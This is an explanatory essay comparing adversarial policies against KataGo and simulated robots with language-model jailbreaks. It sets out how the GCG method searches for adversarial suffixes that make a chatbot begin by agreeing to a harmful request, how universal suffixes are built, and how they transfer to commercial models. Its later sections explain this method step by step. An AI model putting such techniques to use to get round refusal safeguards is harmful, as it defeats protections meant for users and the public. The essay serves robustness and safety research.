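# Persuasive Jailbreaks and Nonsensical Adversarial Suffixes Compared with Adversarial Policies

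## Two kinds of jailbreak, adversarial policies, and how to compare them

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning system is an input designed to make the system fail. The first widely studied attacks targeted image classifiers, which are programs that name the object in a picture. A change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake a pig for an unrelated object. Researchers have since found attacks on game-playing programs and on the language models behind chatbots.

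The open-source program KataGo plays the board game Go better than any human professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games by steering it into a blunder. Most amateurs can beat this opponent, and one of the researchers, a novice, did so. Such an agent is called an adversarial policy. It learns to make one fixed victim fail by acting in an environment they share, without becoming strong at the task. The victim is the trained agent or model under attack, and its weights (the numbers set by training) do not change during the attack.

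Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with such a request anyway. One kind uses an adversarial suffix, a usually unreadable string of text that a search program has optimised and that the attacker adds after the request. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Zou, Wang and colleagues, describes greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the 2023 search method that made these strings widely known. Another kind, the persuasive jailbreak, is readable and presents the refused request with an argument, an appeal or a claim of authority. Researchers have generated such prompts from a catalogue of 40 persuasion techniques.

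A Go program can lose to an opponent that most amateurs would beat, and a nonsensical suffix or a persuasive appeal can jailbreak a chatbot. It is harder than it seems to tell which kind of jailbreak more closely resembles the Go exploit, because the two kinds differ in several ways at once.

### Tokens, policies and training

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Meta's Llama models has about 32,000 tokens, according to Zou and colleagues. The model uses the text so far to compute the probability of each token coming next, adds one token to the end, and repeats the process. Any sequence of tokens is a valid input, so the model processes and continues a string that no person would write just as it does a sentence.

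A policy is a rule that maps a situation to an action, or more often to a probability for each available action, written π(a | s) for action a in situation s. KataGo's neural network supplies a policy for Go, where the situation is the board position and the actions are the legal moves. KataGo also searches ahead before it moves, and the number of positions it examines is called its visits. A language model is also a policy, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. This common form makes it possible to compare a game agent with a chatbot, but it doesn't imply that they have the same weaknesses.

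Game agents usually learn their policies by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its weights so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. The reward can be as sparse as one number at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss. In self-play, the agent's opponent is a copy of itself. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) explains that self-play is attractive because the opponent is always exactly as strong as the learner, so the difficulty rises at the right pace. Idealised versions of self-play also converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but practical versions don't guarantee this, and an agent that meets only its own style of play may never see the positions that a different opponent would set up.

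A chatbot's language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of which no developer would want it to reproduce. Developers then fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower task) to decline harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people rate answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Adam Gleave, who heads the research institute FAR.AI and co-wrote the Go work, offered a guess about the weaknesses of this process when answering a question in his talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024). He suggested that the reward model may capture people's preferences badly enough to reward some harmful answers, and that more of those preferences are lost when the language model learns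 from the reward model, so that the result is "pretty shallow".

Both kinds of system are neural networks, and both compute their outputs in layers. The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations. In a large language model there are thousands of them for each token, and one can treat the whole list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is an arrow along which some property of the input varies. One simple way to find such an arrow is to run many harmful and many harmless requests through the model, average the activations for each group, and subtract:

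d = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

For a new request with activations h, h · d / ‖d‖ gives its position along the direction d. A high value means that the network represents the request much as it represents harmful ones. A harmfulness direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, while a refusal direction separates requests the model will refuse from those it will answer. The two directions may differ, because a model could represent a request as harmful and still answer it. A request's position along a direction also shows only a correlation until someone alters the activations along that direction and the model's behaviour changes.

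### Why the resemblance matters

If only reasons, good or bad, could move a model to drop a refusal, attacks would resemble attempts to persuade a person. The natural defence would be a model with better judgement, one that checks credentials, notices a pretext and weighs an appeal against the harm. If meaningless input also works, part of the problem looks more like a software defect. The attacker does not need to persuade the model, and improving its judgement may not fix the defect.

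Gleave made nearly the same distinction in the same talk. He thought that better internal representations and enough adversarial training, meaning further training on examples of successful attacks, should protect models against adversarial suffixes. But he thought jailbreaks that work by "socially engineering the model" might become a bigger problem as models improve, because a more capable model picks up more of the spurious correlations in its data. The experiments he presented all used strings of optimised or random tokens against models that sort text into two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, so they did not test his forecast about social engineering.

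By 2026, readable attacks were harder to dismiss as amateurish. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave said he had been surprised that many of the most effective techniques "aren't technical at all" and resemble "social engineering a rather credulous individual". According to the programme's notes, almost none of these techniques works in isolation, and optimised gibberish also still works. An attacker can combine the two, using social engineering to get most of the way and optimisation to make the result reliable. Real attacks are therefore hard to sort into two kinds, although experiments can still study each method separately.

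### Earlier comparisons of game agents and language models

The broadest link between the three attacks is a shared definition. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019), which reported attacks on simulated robots before anyone used the method against KataGo, adopts the view that an adversarial example is anything an attacker deliberately builds to make a model err. A robot opponent's odd posture qualifies, as does an unreadable suffix. A false claim of authority also qualifies if complying with a harmful request counts as a mistake. The definition is too broad to show which of these attacks are most alike.

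FAR.AI made the comparison explicit in March 2023 in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. The essay lists language models, robot policies and superhuman Go programs among the systems with "analogous issues" to those of image classifiers, and proposes that current systems are "exploitable by default". FAR.AI chose Go as the hard case because Go programs are designed mainly to withstand a hostile opponent, and KataGo supplements its network with search. It reasoned that if an attack succeeds there, attacks should succeed against most other systems. For language models, the essay relied on a 2022 experiment in which a model stayed exploitable after considerable adversarial training. It came out four months before GCG, so it does not cover the suffixes that now dominate the comparison.

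The same essay considers a rival explanation, that systems may fail under attack because they are still incompetent in ways their average scores hide, and that the problem will fade once they become properly capable. It treats this as plausible but uncertain. It gives a 20% chance that adversarial robustness is solved before transformative AI arrives, a 45% chance that it is solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it is never solved, and labels these figures subjective. "Solved" here means that nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe.

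Later statements rely more heavily on the Go results. Gleave and colleagues grouped the Go exploit with imperceptible static in an image and a distractor sentence in a paragraph, and concluded that worst-case performance lags behind average performance. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) lists Go programs, image classifiers and large language models as systems that fail catastrophically on adversarial inputs. It argues that the difficulty of defending Go programs suggests language models will be harder to defend. Go programs far exceed human ability, attackers can only make legal moves, and in a zero-sum game playing well does not inherently conflict with resisting attack. Language models have none of these advantages. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) draws the same conclusion for "more complicated real-world scenarios". In an interview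 that summer, for an article Scientific American reprinted as *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Gleave said that if researchers could not fix the problem in Go, he saw little near-term prospect of patching "similar issues like jailbreaks in ChatGPT".

He did not say there how similar the failures are, or in what respect. The inference from Go to chatbots is sound only if the failures are of the same kind, and none of these works tests that premise. Stephen Casper of MIT, an outside commenter in the same article, made a more general point. He took the Go results as strong evidence that it is hard to make advanced models behave robustly, which could be true whether or not a jailbreak works like a Go trap. Language-model researchers have tended to draw comparisons with attacks on image classifiers. Zou and colleagues present GCG as a descendant of those attacks, with the added difficulty that pixels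 vary continuously and tokens do not. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, one of the method's co-authors, showed a picture that a classifier labels as guacamole with 99% confidence, and took it as a sign of something fundamental about all machine-learning models.

Gleave spent most of a decade arguing that attackers had the upper hand, but in the 2026 interview he said he now thinks defenders can have it where the danger is a language model giving detailed help with a harmful request over many turns. He was discussing a FAR.AI test of roughly 1,500 combined jailbreaks on four proprietary models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood them all, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro yielded hundreds that worked on at least three quarters of the questions in some field of harm. The test left out attackers who adjust their prompt after each refusal, so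 it sets only a minimum standard. Gleave's reason for hope is that a jailbroken chatbot has to understand what the attacker wants and keep cooperating for thousands of tokens without any monitoring program noticing, whereas noise in an image only has to flip one label. This limits the analogy with adversarial policies, because a Go program can lose without understanding anything about its opponent's purpose.

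### Six questions

Calling two failures similar tells the reader little unless we specify how. The following questions apply to adversarial policies, adversarial suffixes and persuasive jailbreaks, and two attacks may be similar on some questions and different on others.

1. Did the attacker find the input by search against a fixed victim? When the victim's weights stay put, an attacker can try, measure and try again. Gleave and colleagues show that a two-player game then becomes a single-player problem, because the victim's replies are simply part of the environment. Such a search keeps whatever works and needs no theory of why. Someone who writes an argument usually starts from an idea of what ought to move the reader, though nothing prevents a search over arguments.

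2. Does the input offer the victim a consideration in favour of what it then does? A consideration is something that would count towards the act if it were true. A false claim to be a physician qualifies, because a real physician might be entitled to the answer. The question concerns only what the input contains, and a prompt may contain a reason that has no effect.

3. Does the attack survive changes of form that keep the content? One can paraphrase a prompt or translate it, and one can rearrange stones on a Go board that have no bearing on the fight. An attack that works through its content should come through such changes more or less intact. If it collapses when a few tokens change, the exact form was doing the work.

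4. Does the victim misjudge its situation, or judge rightly and act wrongly? KataGo produces an estimate of its chance of winning at every move, so its judgement is open to inspection. A chatbot has no comparable gauge, and researchers have to infer what it registers from its activations, for instance from harmfulness and refusal directions.

5. Would a competent person be taken in? Tseng and colleagues build this into one of their definitions of robustness: a Go program is "human robust" if no opponent can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not commit. The standard is harder to apply to conversation, where competent people do fall for false credentials. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* also raises the possibility that humans have adversarial examples of their own, which are harder to find because experiments on people are expensive.

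6. Does closing one exploit leave others? Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that AI companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, and that researchers consistently find techniques that get round the safeguards. A new exploit may be a variant of the old one, in which case the repair never reached the underlying weakness, or it may use a different weakness altogether. The cost of finding it matters as well, since a defence that leaves exploits in place but makes each one far more expensive has still achieved something.

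## How adversarial policies beat trained robots and Go programs

An opponent who never changes is much easier to exploit than one who adapts, and rock-paper-scissors shows why. Suppose a program plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, and keeps to those proportions whatever happens. Score a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. An attacker who always plays paper beats the rocks, draws with the papers and loses to the scissors, so the average score per game is

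0.40 × 1 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.30 × (−1) = 0.10

Always playing rock earns 0.30 − 0.30 = 0, and always playing scissors earns 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10. A mixture of the three moves earns a weighted average of their scores, so no strategy does better than always playing paper. The attacker can find this out without knowing the program's proportions, by trying each move for a thousand games or so and keeping the one with the best score.

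Constant paper is also a terrible strategy, because it loses every game to constant scissors. Constant scissors loses to the original program by 0.10 a game on average, and the program loses to constant paper, so the three can't be ranked from best to worst. This pattern, called non-transitivity, is a sign that a strategy wins by exploiting one opponent's weakness, since a player who was simply stronger would beat the third player too.

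The 0.10 is the program's exploitability, the amount by which the best possible reply outscores perfect play by both sides. Perfect play scores zero in this game, and a program that played each move a third of the time would have an exploitability of zero. Nobody can calculate exploitability for Go, which has roughly 10^172 possible positions. Training an adversary gives a lower bound, because the best possible reply must do at least as well as the trained adversary.

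### Freezing the victim

Gleave and colleagues set up their attack on simulated robots in the same way. In a two-player game, the next state depends on the current state s, the attacker's action a_α and the victim's action a_v. Write T for the rule that gives the probabilities of the next state s′, and R_α for the attacker's reward. If the victim's policy π_v is fixed, its action is just a random draw that depends on s, and one can fold that draw into the rules of the game:

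T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_v)

R′_α(s, a_α, s′) = R_α(s, a_α, a_v, s′), where a_v ~ π_v(· | s)

The victim's action no longer appears on the left-hand side, so the attacker has a single-player problem of finding the policy that collects the most reward over time. In the robot experiments, the attacker could watch the victim's actions but could not inspect its weights or activations, so it didn't know T_α and had to learn by reinforcement learning.

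Assuming a fixed victim is realistic for many deployed systems. Developers of safety-critical software usually validate a model and then freeze it so later training can't introduce new faults.

### Robots that fall over

The victims were simulated robots that Trapit Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. In the game You Shall Not Pass, two humanoid robots start face to face, and one tries to run across a finish line while the other tries to block it. An ordinary trained blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games. Gleave and colleagues trained an adversarial blocker for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the victims' training, and rewarded it only for the final result. It stopped the runner in 86% of games without standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over without the two robots touching.

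To test whether the blocker's body on the floor was simply a good obstacle, the researchers "masked" the runner by replacing its information about the opponent's joints with fixed values from a typical starting position. The masked runner could still collide with the blocker but couldn't see its movements.

| Blocker | Win rate against the normal runner | Win rate against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
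| Ordinary trained opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial policy | 86% | about 1% |

The runner lost 86% of its games when it could see the adversary and won 99% when it could not. Against an ordinary opponent, being unable to see made the runner do worse, as expected. The adversary's posture therefore beat the runner through what the runner observed, and hardly at all by physical obstruction. An ideal reasoner never does worse with more information, because it can always ignore what is irrelevant, but the runner's network had not learned to ignore the posture of an opponent that posed no threat.

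The runner had trained only against competent opponents, but unfamiliarity alone does not explain its defeat. Gleave and colleagues tried two unfamiliar opponents that nobody had optimised, one that moved at random and one that exerted no force. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo wrestling. Unfamiliar opponents did better in a penalty shootout called Kick and Defend, where the random and motionless goalkeepers won as often as 30% to 50% of the time. The adversary won more often than they did, but the kicker was fragile even against opponents that had not been optimised.

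The rules of the sumo game also shaped the exploit. A wrestler that falls loses at once, so instead of collapsing, the adversary learned to kneel in a stable position at the centre of the ring. Kneeling is a more recognisable tactic than lying in a heap, and its success depended heavily on the victim. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle the kneeling adversary. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary trained opponents did.

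### What happens inside the victim

The researchers recorded 128 activations from the victim's policy network at each time step. They fitted a statistical model to the activations from games against an ordinary opponent, then used it to calculate how probable the activations from other games were. The activations from games against the adversary were the least probable, and they varied more from one time step to the next than activations in normal play.

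This agrees with the masking test, but it doesn't fully explain the falls. The random opponent produced activations only slightly more probable than the adversary's, yet it almost never won in two of the three humanoid games. Unusual activations evidently accompany the failure but aren't enough to cause it. The adversary must have learned to produce unusual states that also lead to bad actions, and the analysis does not show how those states differ from other unusual ones.

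Gleave and colleagues suspected that larger observations make a victim more vulnerable, since image classifiers seem more vulnerable when their inputs have more dimensions. They compared sumo between humanoids, where the victim observes 24 numbers describing the adversary's joint positions, with sumo between four-legged "ants", where it observes 15. The adversary did much worse against the ants. This is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the two bodies differ in other ways, and a four-legged robot is presumably harder to topple.

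A later experiment, in Lim and Soh's *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), suggests that the hypothesis is incomplete. A robot had to move two boxes to a cart, and its input was about a dozen numbers that described the whole situation exactly. A simulated human on the other side of a road could walk around but could not cross to interfere. Although the human's position was irrelevant to the task, adversarial humans cut the robots' average returns by up to 126%, often just by staying near the edge of the map, which made the robot freeze. The drop could exceed 100% because penalties for wasted time can make returns negative. Some adversaries did as much harm to robots they had not been trained against.

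Lim and Soh also found that novelty mattered more in their setting. The robots had trained beside a human who took random steps and so covered only part of the map. When the researchers trained new robots beside a human who wandered more widely, the existing adversaries no longer had a noticeable effect. The researchers doubted, however, that training could cover the possibilities so thoroughly in an environment more complex than this small one.

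Further training helped the humanoid runner less. When Gleave and colleagues trained it on games against the adversary, that adversary's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. But new adversaries trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first originally had. They did this by lying down and tripping the runner, which depends much less on confusing it.

### Training an opponent for KataGo

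Robots are easy to unbalance, and the victims in those experiments were not especially good at their games. The Go program KataGo is a harder target. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually of 19 × 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures all its stones. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

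For any position, KataGo's network outputs a policy and an estimate of the chance of winning. When KataGo uses search to choose a move, it builds a tree of possible continuations, mostly extending the lines that look promising, and then plays the move it has examined most.

Wang and colleagues changed two parts of this procedure to produce an adversary. They replaced self-play with what they call victim-play, in which the learner plays every game against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learns only from the positions where it was its own turn, because the aim is to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it. They also changed the search. An ordinary Go program assumes when it looks ahead that the opponent will reply much as it would itself, which is sensible in self-play but wrong against a specific victim. Their version chooses the attacker's own moves in the usual way, by estimated value plus a bonus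 for moves it has seldom examined. At each of the victim's turns it consults KataGo's network and draws a reply:

a_v ~ π_v(· | s)

The adversary can therefore predict what KataGo in particular would do next. This model is perfect if KataGo plays without search, but it underestimates KataGo's strength if KataGo does search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's search inside the adversary's, which takes more compute the more positions KataGo examines. Both versions require more access than the robot attack did, because the attacker must query KataGo's network on any position it chooses, though it never reads the network's weights.

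The adversary's network started from random weights, so at first it would have lost almost every game to a superhuman program. It could still learn something from lost games, because it was also trained to predict details such as who would own each point. To make the start easier, the researchers first matched it with old, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. The random start also helped by encouraging the network to look for weaknesses instead of becoming another strong player.

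### The pass attack and the argument about scoring

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. At that setting, KataGo is about as strong as one of the top 100 players in Europe. The adversary claimed one corner of the board, let KataGo surround the rest, and scattered weak stones through KataGo's area. KataGo could easily have captured those stones, but it passed instead. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game because Go ends after two passes in a row.

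The adversary won because of how the games were scored. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, a standard set for computer Go, a player gets no credit for an empty area that also borders enemy stones. The adversary therefore scored its corner, which had no KataGo stones in it, while KataGo got nothing for the large area containing the adversary's stray stones. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and it won the three games in which it did not pass. After playing its last stone, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% in every game and its winning margin at about 134 points on average. Passing at that point would make it lose by about 86 points.

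Many Go players were unimpressed by the attack in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*. Human players usually agree at the end of a game which stones are dead and remove them before counting, and KataGo would have won under that custom. In an online discussion of the paper, several people argued that the attack exploited a technicality of automatic scoring and that KataGo was behaving as its human users would want.

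One of the researchers replied that the technicality was part of KataGo's training. KataGo practises under many sets of rules, and its network receives the current set as an input. KataGo would not have won the example games under any area-scoring rules it had ever supported. Wang and colleagues add in their paper that they switched off the optional features that make KataGo pass early for the convenience of human opponents. KataGo's creator, David Wu, estimated that games under the rules they used made up a few per cent of its training data, or perhaps 10% or 20% counting rules that differ only in irrelevant ways.

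A critic in the discussion accepted most of this but questioned what it proved. The network could have trained under a rule without meeting enough positions where the rule mattered. KataGo also normally searches, and even a brief search considers what happens if both sides pass. More search did weaken the attack. With its best model of the victim, the adversary beat KataGo in 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16 visits. The pass attack therefore exposed a real error by KataGo's network under rules it had trained on, but the complete program rarely makes that error, and the result is little evidence of how well KataGo judges a fight.

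Wang and colleagues settled part of the dispute by prohibiting KataGo from passing until its only remaining legal moves were inside territory it could not lose. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this restricted version, which confirms that passing had caused KataGo's earlier defeats. They then trained a second adversary against the restricted KataGo, which could not be tricked into passing too early.

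### The cyclic attack

This adversary took much longer to train, about 14% of the computing power behind KataGo, and it found a different kind of weakness. It beat KataGo in all of 1,000 games when KataGo played without search. At 4,096 visits per move, where the researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human, it still won 97.3% of 1,000 games. That result is against the normal KataGo, which was free to pass. The restricted version lost 95.7% of its games at the same setting, so the restriction didn't create the weakness. (Searching further lowers the adversary's win rate without removing the problem.)

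The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it. Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur player on the research team, goes through one such game in *Game analysis*, a page on the project's website. The adversary plays poor moves from the start, and by move 9 KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 90%. On move 20 the adversary starts a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board, a group that any good player would consider dead. From move 74 it uses those stones as bait. KataGo gradually surrounds them with a ring of its own stones, and over the next hundred moves or more the adversary surrounds the ring from outside.

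Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thought someone with only a few months of Go experience might have found the right move. KataGo played elsewhere and could no longer save the ring, and the adversary won by 83.5 points.

No single move in this plan has to look suspicious. In a game where Pelrine used the method, he reached a position in which completing the ring was KataGo's best move. Every stone is visible on the board, and the adversary doesn't rely on an unusual rule. It also doesn't win by reading further ahead, since giving it more than 600 visits per move brought no improvement and may have made it play worse.

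As with the humanoid robots, strange behaviour worked much less well when it was not optimised against the victim. The researchers tried hard-coded opponents that played random moves, filled in the edges of the board, followed a spiral or mirrored KataGo's moves. Filling in the edges won almost half its games as White against the normal KataGo without search, helped by the bonus points that White gets for moving second. None of these opponents worked well against KataGo with the restriction on passing.

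### What KataGo misjudges

KataGo's own estimates show the error. In the games it lost, it typically predicted victory with more than 99% confidence for most of the game, and often did not predict a loss until one move before the capture. In some games the estimate swung wildly first. *Game analysis* describes a game in which KataGo's estimated chance of winning was 91% on move 248, below 1% on move 250 and back above 99% on move 254. The estimate then fell, recovered and fell again before the adversary captured the ring on move 273. The adversary's estimates for the same positions changed more slowly and were less confident.

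Wu proposed that a network like KataGo's may count the liberties of a ring-shaped group several times and so evaluate the group as safe. Such a network passes information from each point to its neighbours, layer by layer. On a ring, the information can travel all the way round, and the network may not detect that it has come back to a point already counted. Rings are rare in normal play, so self-play would seldom have corrected the error. This remains a hypothesis, and a Go program built on a vision transformer, a type of network that doesn't pass information only between neighbours, was also vulnerable, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

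The evidence that the ring itself matters is stronger than the evidence for Wu's mechanism. Wang and colleagues took positions that contained a ring and altered one or two stones to break it. These changes kept the best move and the fate of every group the same and shifted the score by at most one point, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards completely differently. Wu also reported, in the discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, that KataGo handles other surrounded groups correctly and that, across many positions, breaking the ring while keeping the other tactical features removes its error.

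The researchers used these pairs of boards to look for the error inside the network. Each layer of this KataGo network has 256 channels, each a grid with one activation per point on the board. In the early layers, the ring and the broken ring produced similar activations. At layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels stood out when the researchers showed one ring position to both the original KataGo and a later version retrained on such positions. The difference was fainter for a ring in no danger, and it vanished in a control pair where the altered stone had nothing to do with a ring.

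The network's response to rings is easy to see at layer 26, but the error may begin earlier. The retrained network gradually diverges from the original after about layer 11, and the difference becomes pronounced around layer 16 and especially at layers 21 and 22. Nobody changed the activations in those channels to test whether KataGo's judgement would change, so the evidence for their role is only correlational. The evidence for the ring's role is stronger, because the researchers altered the board and KataGo's evaluation changed as a result.

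### Amateurs, other programs and a human attacker

Tony Wang, the paper's first author, was the novice on the research team who beat the adversary. He beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and the earlier pass adversary by more than 250 points in each of two games, according to *Human games* on the project's website. The researchers also let the public play the cyclic adversary on an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games it had a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

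This is the rock-paper-scissors pattern again. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and beginners beat the adversary. However, the adversary planned its moves against humans as if they were KataGo. The researchers doubted that a better model of human play would have helped much, because the adversary already did poorly against some other versions of KataGo.

The adversary also did poorly against other programs. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are far below its 97.3% against KataGo, but still higher than a novice-level player could expect, since even the best humans almost never beat either program. The adversary's search kept predicting KataGo's replies, so it constantly mispredicted the other programs' moves, and the drop may not mean that the weakness belongs mainly to KataGo.

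Pelrine's games support the second explanation. He learned the method by studying the adversary's game records, then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on the same server. In the game he lost, he captured the ring as planned, but the bot had enough points elsewhere. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

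Other people have since used the method against several more programs, including ELF OpenGo. Misjudging rings is evidently common among strong Go programs, but the adversary's exact way of setting the trap did not carry over. A person who understands the aim can adjust when the opponent plays an unexpected move. Low automatic transfer therefore shows only that a particular attacker is specialised, and other systems may still have the weakness.

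### Odd postures and learnable traps

In both the robot and Go results, an attacker optimised its behaviour against a frozen victim, but the exploits it found are of different types. The fallen blocker puts its body into positions that disturb the runner's network. The masking test showed that the harm comes through the runner's observations, but Gleave and colleagues found no general description of the postures that work, and the adversary's movements looked random and uncoordinated to them. A person who watched the videos would learn that falling down beats this runner, but not why it works or which way to fall.

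The cyclic attack relies on a kind of position that people can name and recognise. Pelrine could explain the plan in a few steps: get the victim to surround a small group, surround the victim's ring of stones in turn, and capture it before the victim defends, while holding enough of the rest of the board. The plan works with different openings, in different parts of the board and against different opponents, but it fails without the ring, even if only one stone has changed. Once researchers knew this, they could predict which new positions KataGo would misjudge, which nobody could do for the robots' postures. Pelrine also learned another method from an adversary, the "gift attack", and later used it against retrained versions of KataGo.

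Neither type needs the attacker to understand the weakness in advance. Wang and colleagues did not know that Go programs misjudged rings until after they had trained the adversary. Its early wins came against a weak version of KataGo, and Pelrine's team could find no consistent strategy in them. About 40% of the way through training, it was luring stronger versions into forming large groups with few liberties. Most of these groups were not rings, but it later settled on rings. Towards the end, it learned to make the decisive move several turns before the capture, early enough that KataGo missed the threat even when searching ahead. A human could learn the resulting strategy.

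## How an optimised suffix makes a language model comply

Pelrine could learn the cyclic attack from game records because the attack contained a plan. An adversarial suffix gives a human reader much less to learn from, since most of it looks like scraps of unrelated text and nobody wrote it to mean anything. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) kept the weights of open models fixed and had a program search for text that improved a score it could calculate.

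### What the search aims for

Zou and colleagues searched for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing and restating the user's request. They scored only this opening and did not specify the rest of the reply. They rejected the more obvious score, the probability of one particular harmful answer, because a request has many possible answers and the chosen one may be improbable even for a model that would comply. That score would also tie the suffix to a single request.

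This can work because a language model's own words become part of the text it continues. After an opening that agrees to the request, an answer is usually more probable than a refusal. Zou and colleagues describe the model as switching into a "mode" in which it then produces the harmful content. The restatement also matters, because a search that rewarded only a first word of agreement could succeed with an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke.

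Write x for the whole prompt, including the suffix, and t₁, …, t_H for the tokens of the desired opening. The probability of the opening is a product with one factor for each token:

p(opening | x) = p(t₁ | x) × p(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × p(t_H | x, t₁, …, t_H₋₁)

The search looks for the suffix that gives the lowest loss:

L(x) = −log p(opening | x)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the opening has three tokens, and that before the attack the model gives them probabilities of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.8. The opening then has a probability of 0.0004, and the loss (using natural logarithms) is 7.82. The first token is where agreement and refusal diverge. If a suffix raises that token's probability to 0.6 and leaves the others unchanged, the opening's probability rises to 0.24 and the loss falls to 1.43.

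### Choosing which token to swap

Trying every possible suffix would take too much computation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, changing one token in a ten-token string allows about 320,000 alternatives, and testing each of them means running the model. Attacks on image classifiers avoid this problem by using the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each input number changes, to adjust every pixel slightly in the direction that helps. This method can't be applied directly to a suffix, because a token can't be adjusted slightly, only replaced with another token.

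GCG calculates a gradient anyway by representing each token of the suffix as a list of 32,000 numbers, with a 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary and zeros everywhere else. The gradient estimates how the loss would change if one of the zeros grew slightly. This is only a rough guide to how much the corresponding token would help as a replacement, because a real swap changes that zero all the way to 1 and the original 1 to zero. GCG therefore uses the gradient to draw up a shortlist of swaps, runs the model on a sample of them, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and starts again from the new string.

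GCG differs only slightly from an earlier method called AutoPrompt, which also used gradients to shortlist tokens. AutoPrompt chose a position in the string before comparing replacements, whereas GCG compares candidates at every position. Zou and colleagues tested both methods on Vicuna-7B, a small open model fine-tuned on ChatGPT's replies. GCG made the model output 88 of 100 harmful target sentences exactly, compared with 25 for AutoPrompt.

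### One suffix for many requests

The same search can also be used to look for a suffix that works on requests that weren't used in the search. The program adds up the losses for several requests and looks for a single string that lowers the total. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 others. It worked on 98% of those with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. These figures measure the suffix's universality, the share of harmful requests for which it works.

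On Llama-2, the shared suffix worked on 84% of unseen requests, while running a separate search for each request succeeded only 56% of the time. This may be because a search over many requests is less likely to get stuck. Since the shared suffix works on so many unseen requests, its effect can't depend much on what each request says.

The suffixes transferred to commercial models whose weights the researchers couldn't read, and this result attracted the most attention. The researchers optimised the suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, another family of open models, and added them to 388 requests. The last column of the table counts a request as a success if at least one of several suffixes worked on it.

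| Victim (2023) | Request alone | One suffix | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

Zou and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's models did badly against the suffixes partly because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's replies and so resembled ChatGPT. They also noticed that the suffixes transferred better to other models during the first half of a search, then worse as the program kept fitting them to the source models. The Go adversary was similarly specialised, beating KataGo almost every time but other Go programs only rarely.

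Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, later repeated the transfer experiment on 13 open models and found that suffixes did not transfer consistently. Suffixes made with the 2023 method produced no additional harmful answers from three of the models trained on human preferences. Optimising directly on such a model didn't always help. Three suffixes made for Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers were much easier to attack, even though they refused most harmful requests that had no suffix.

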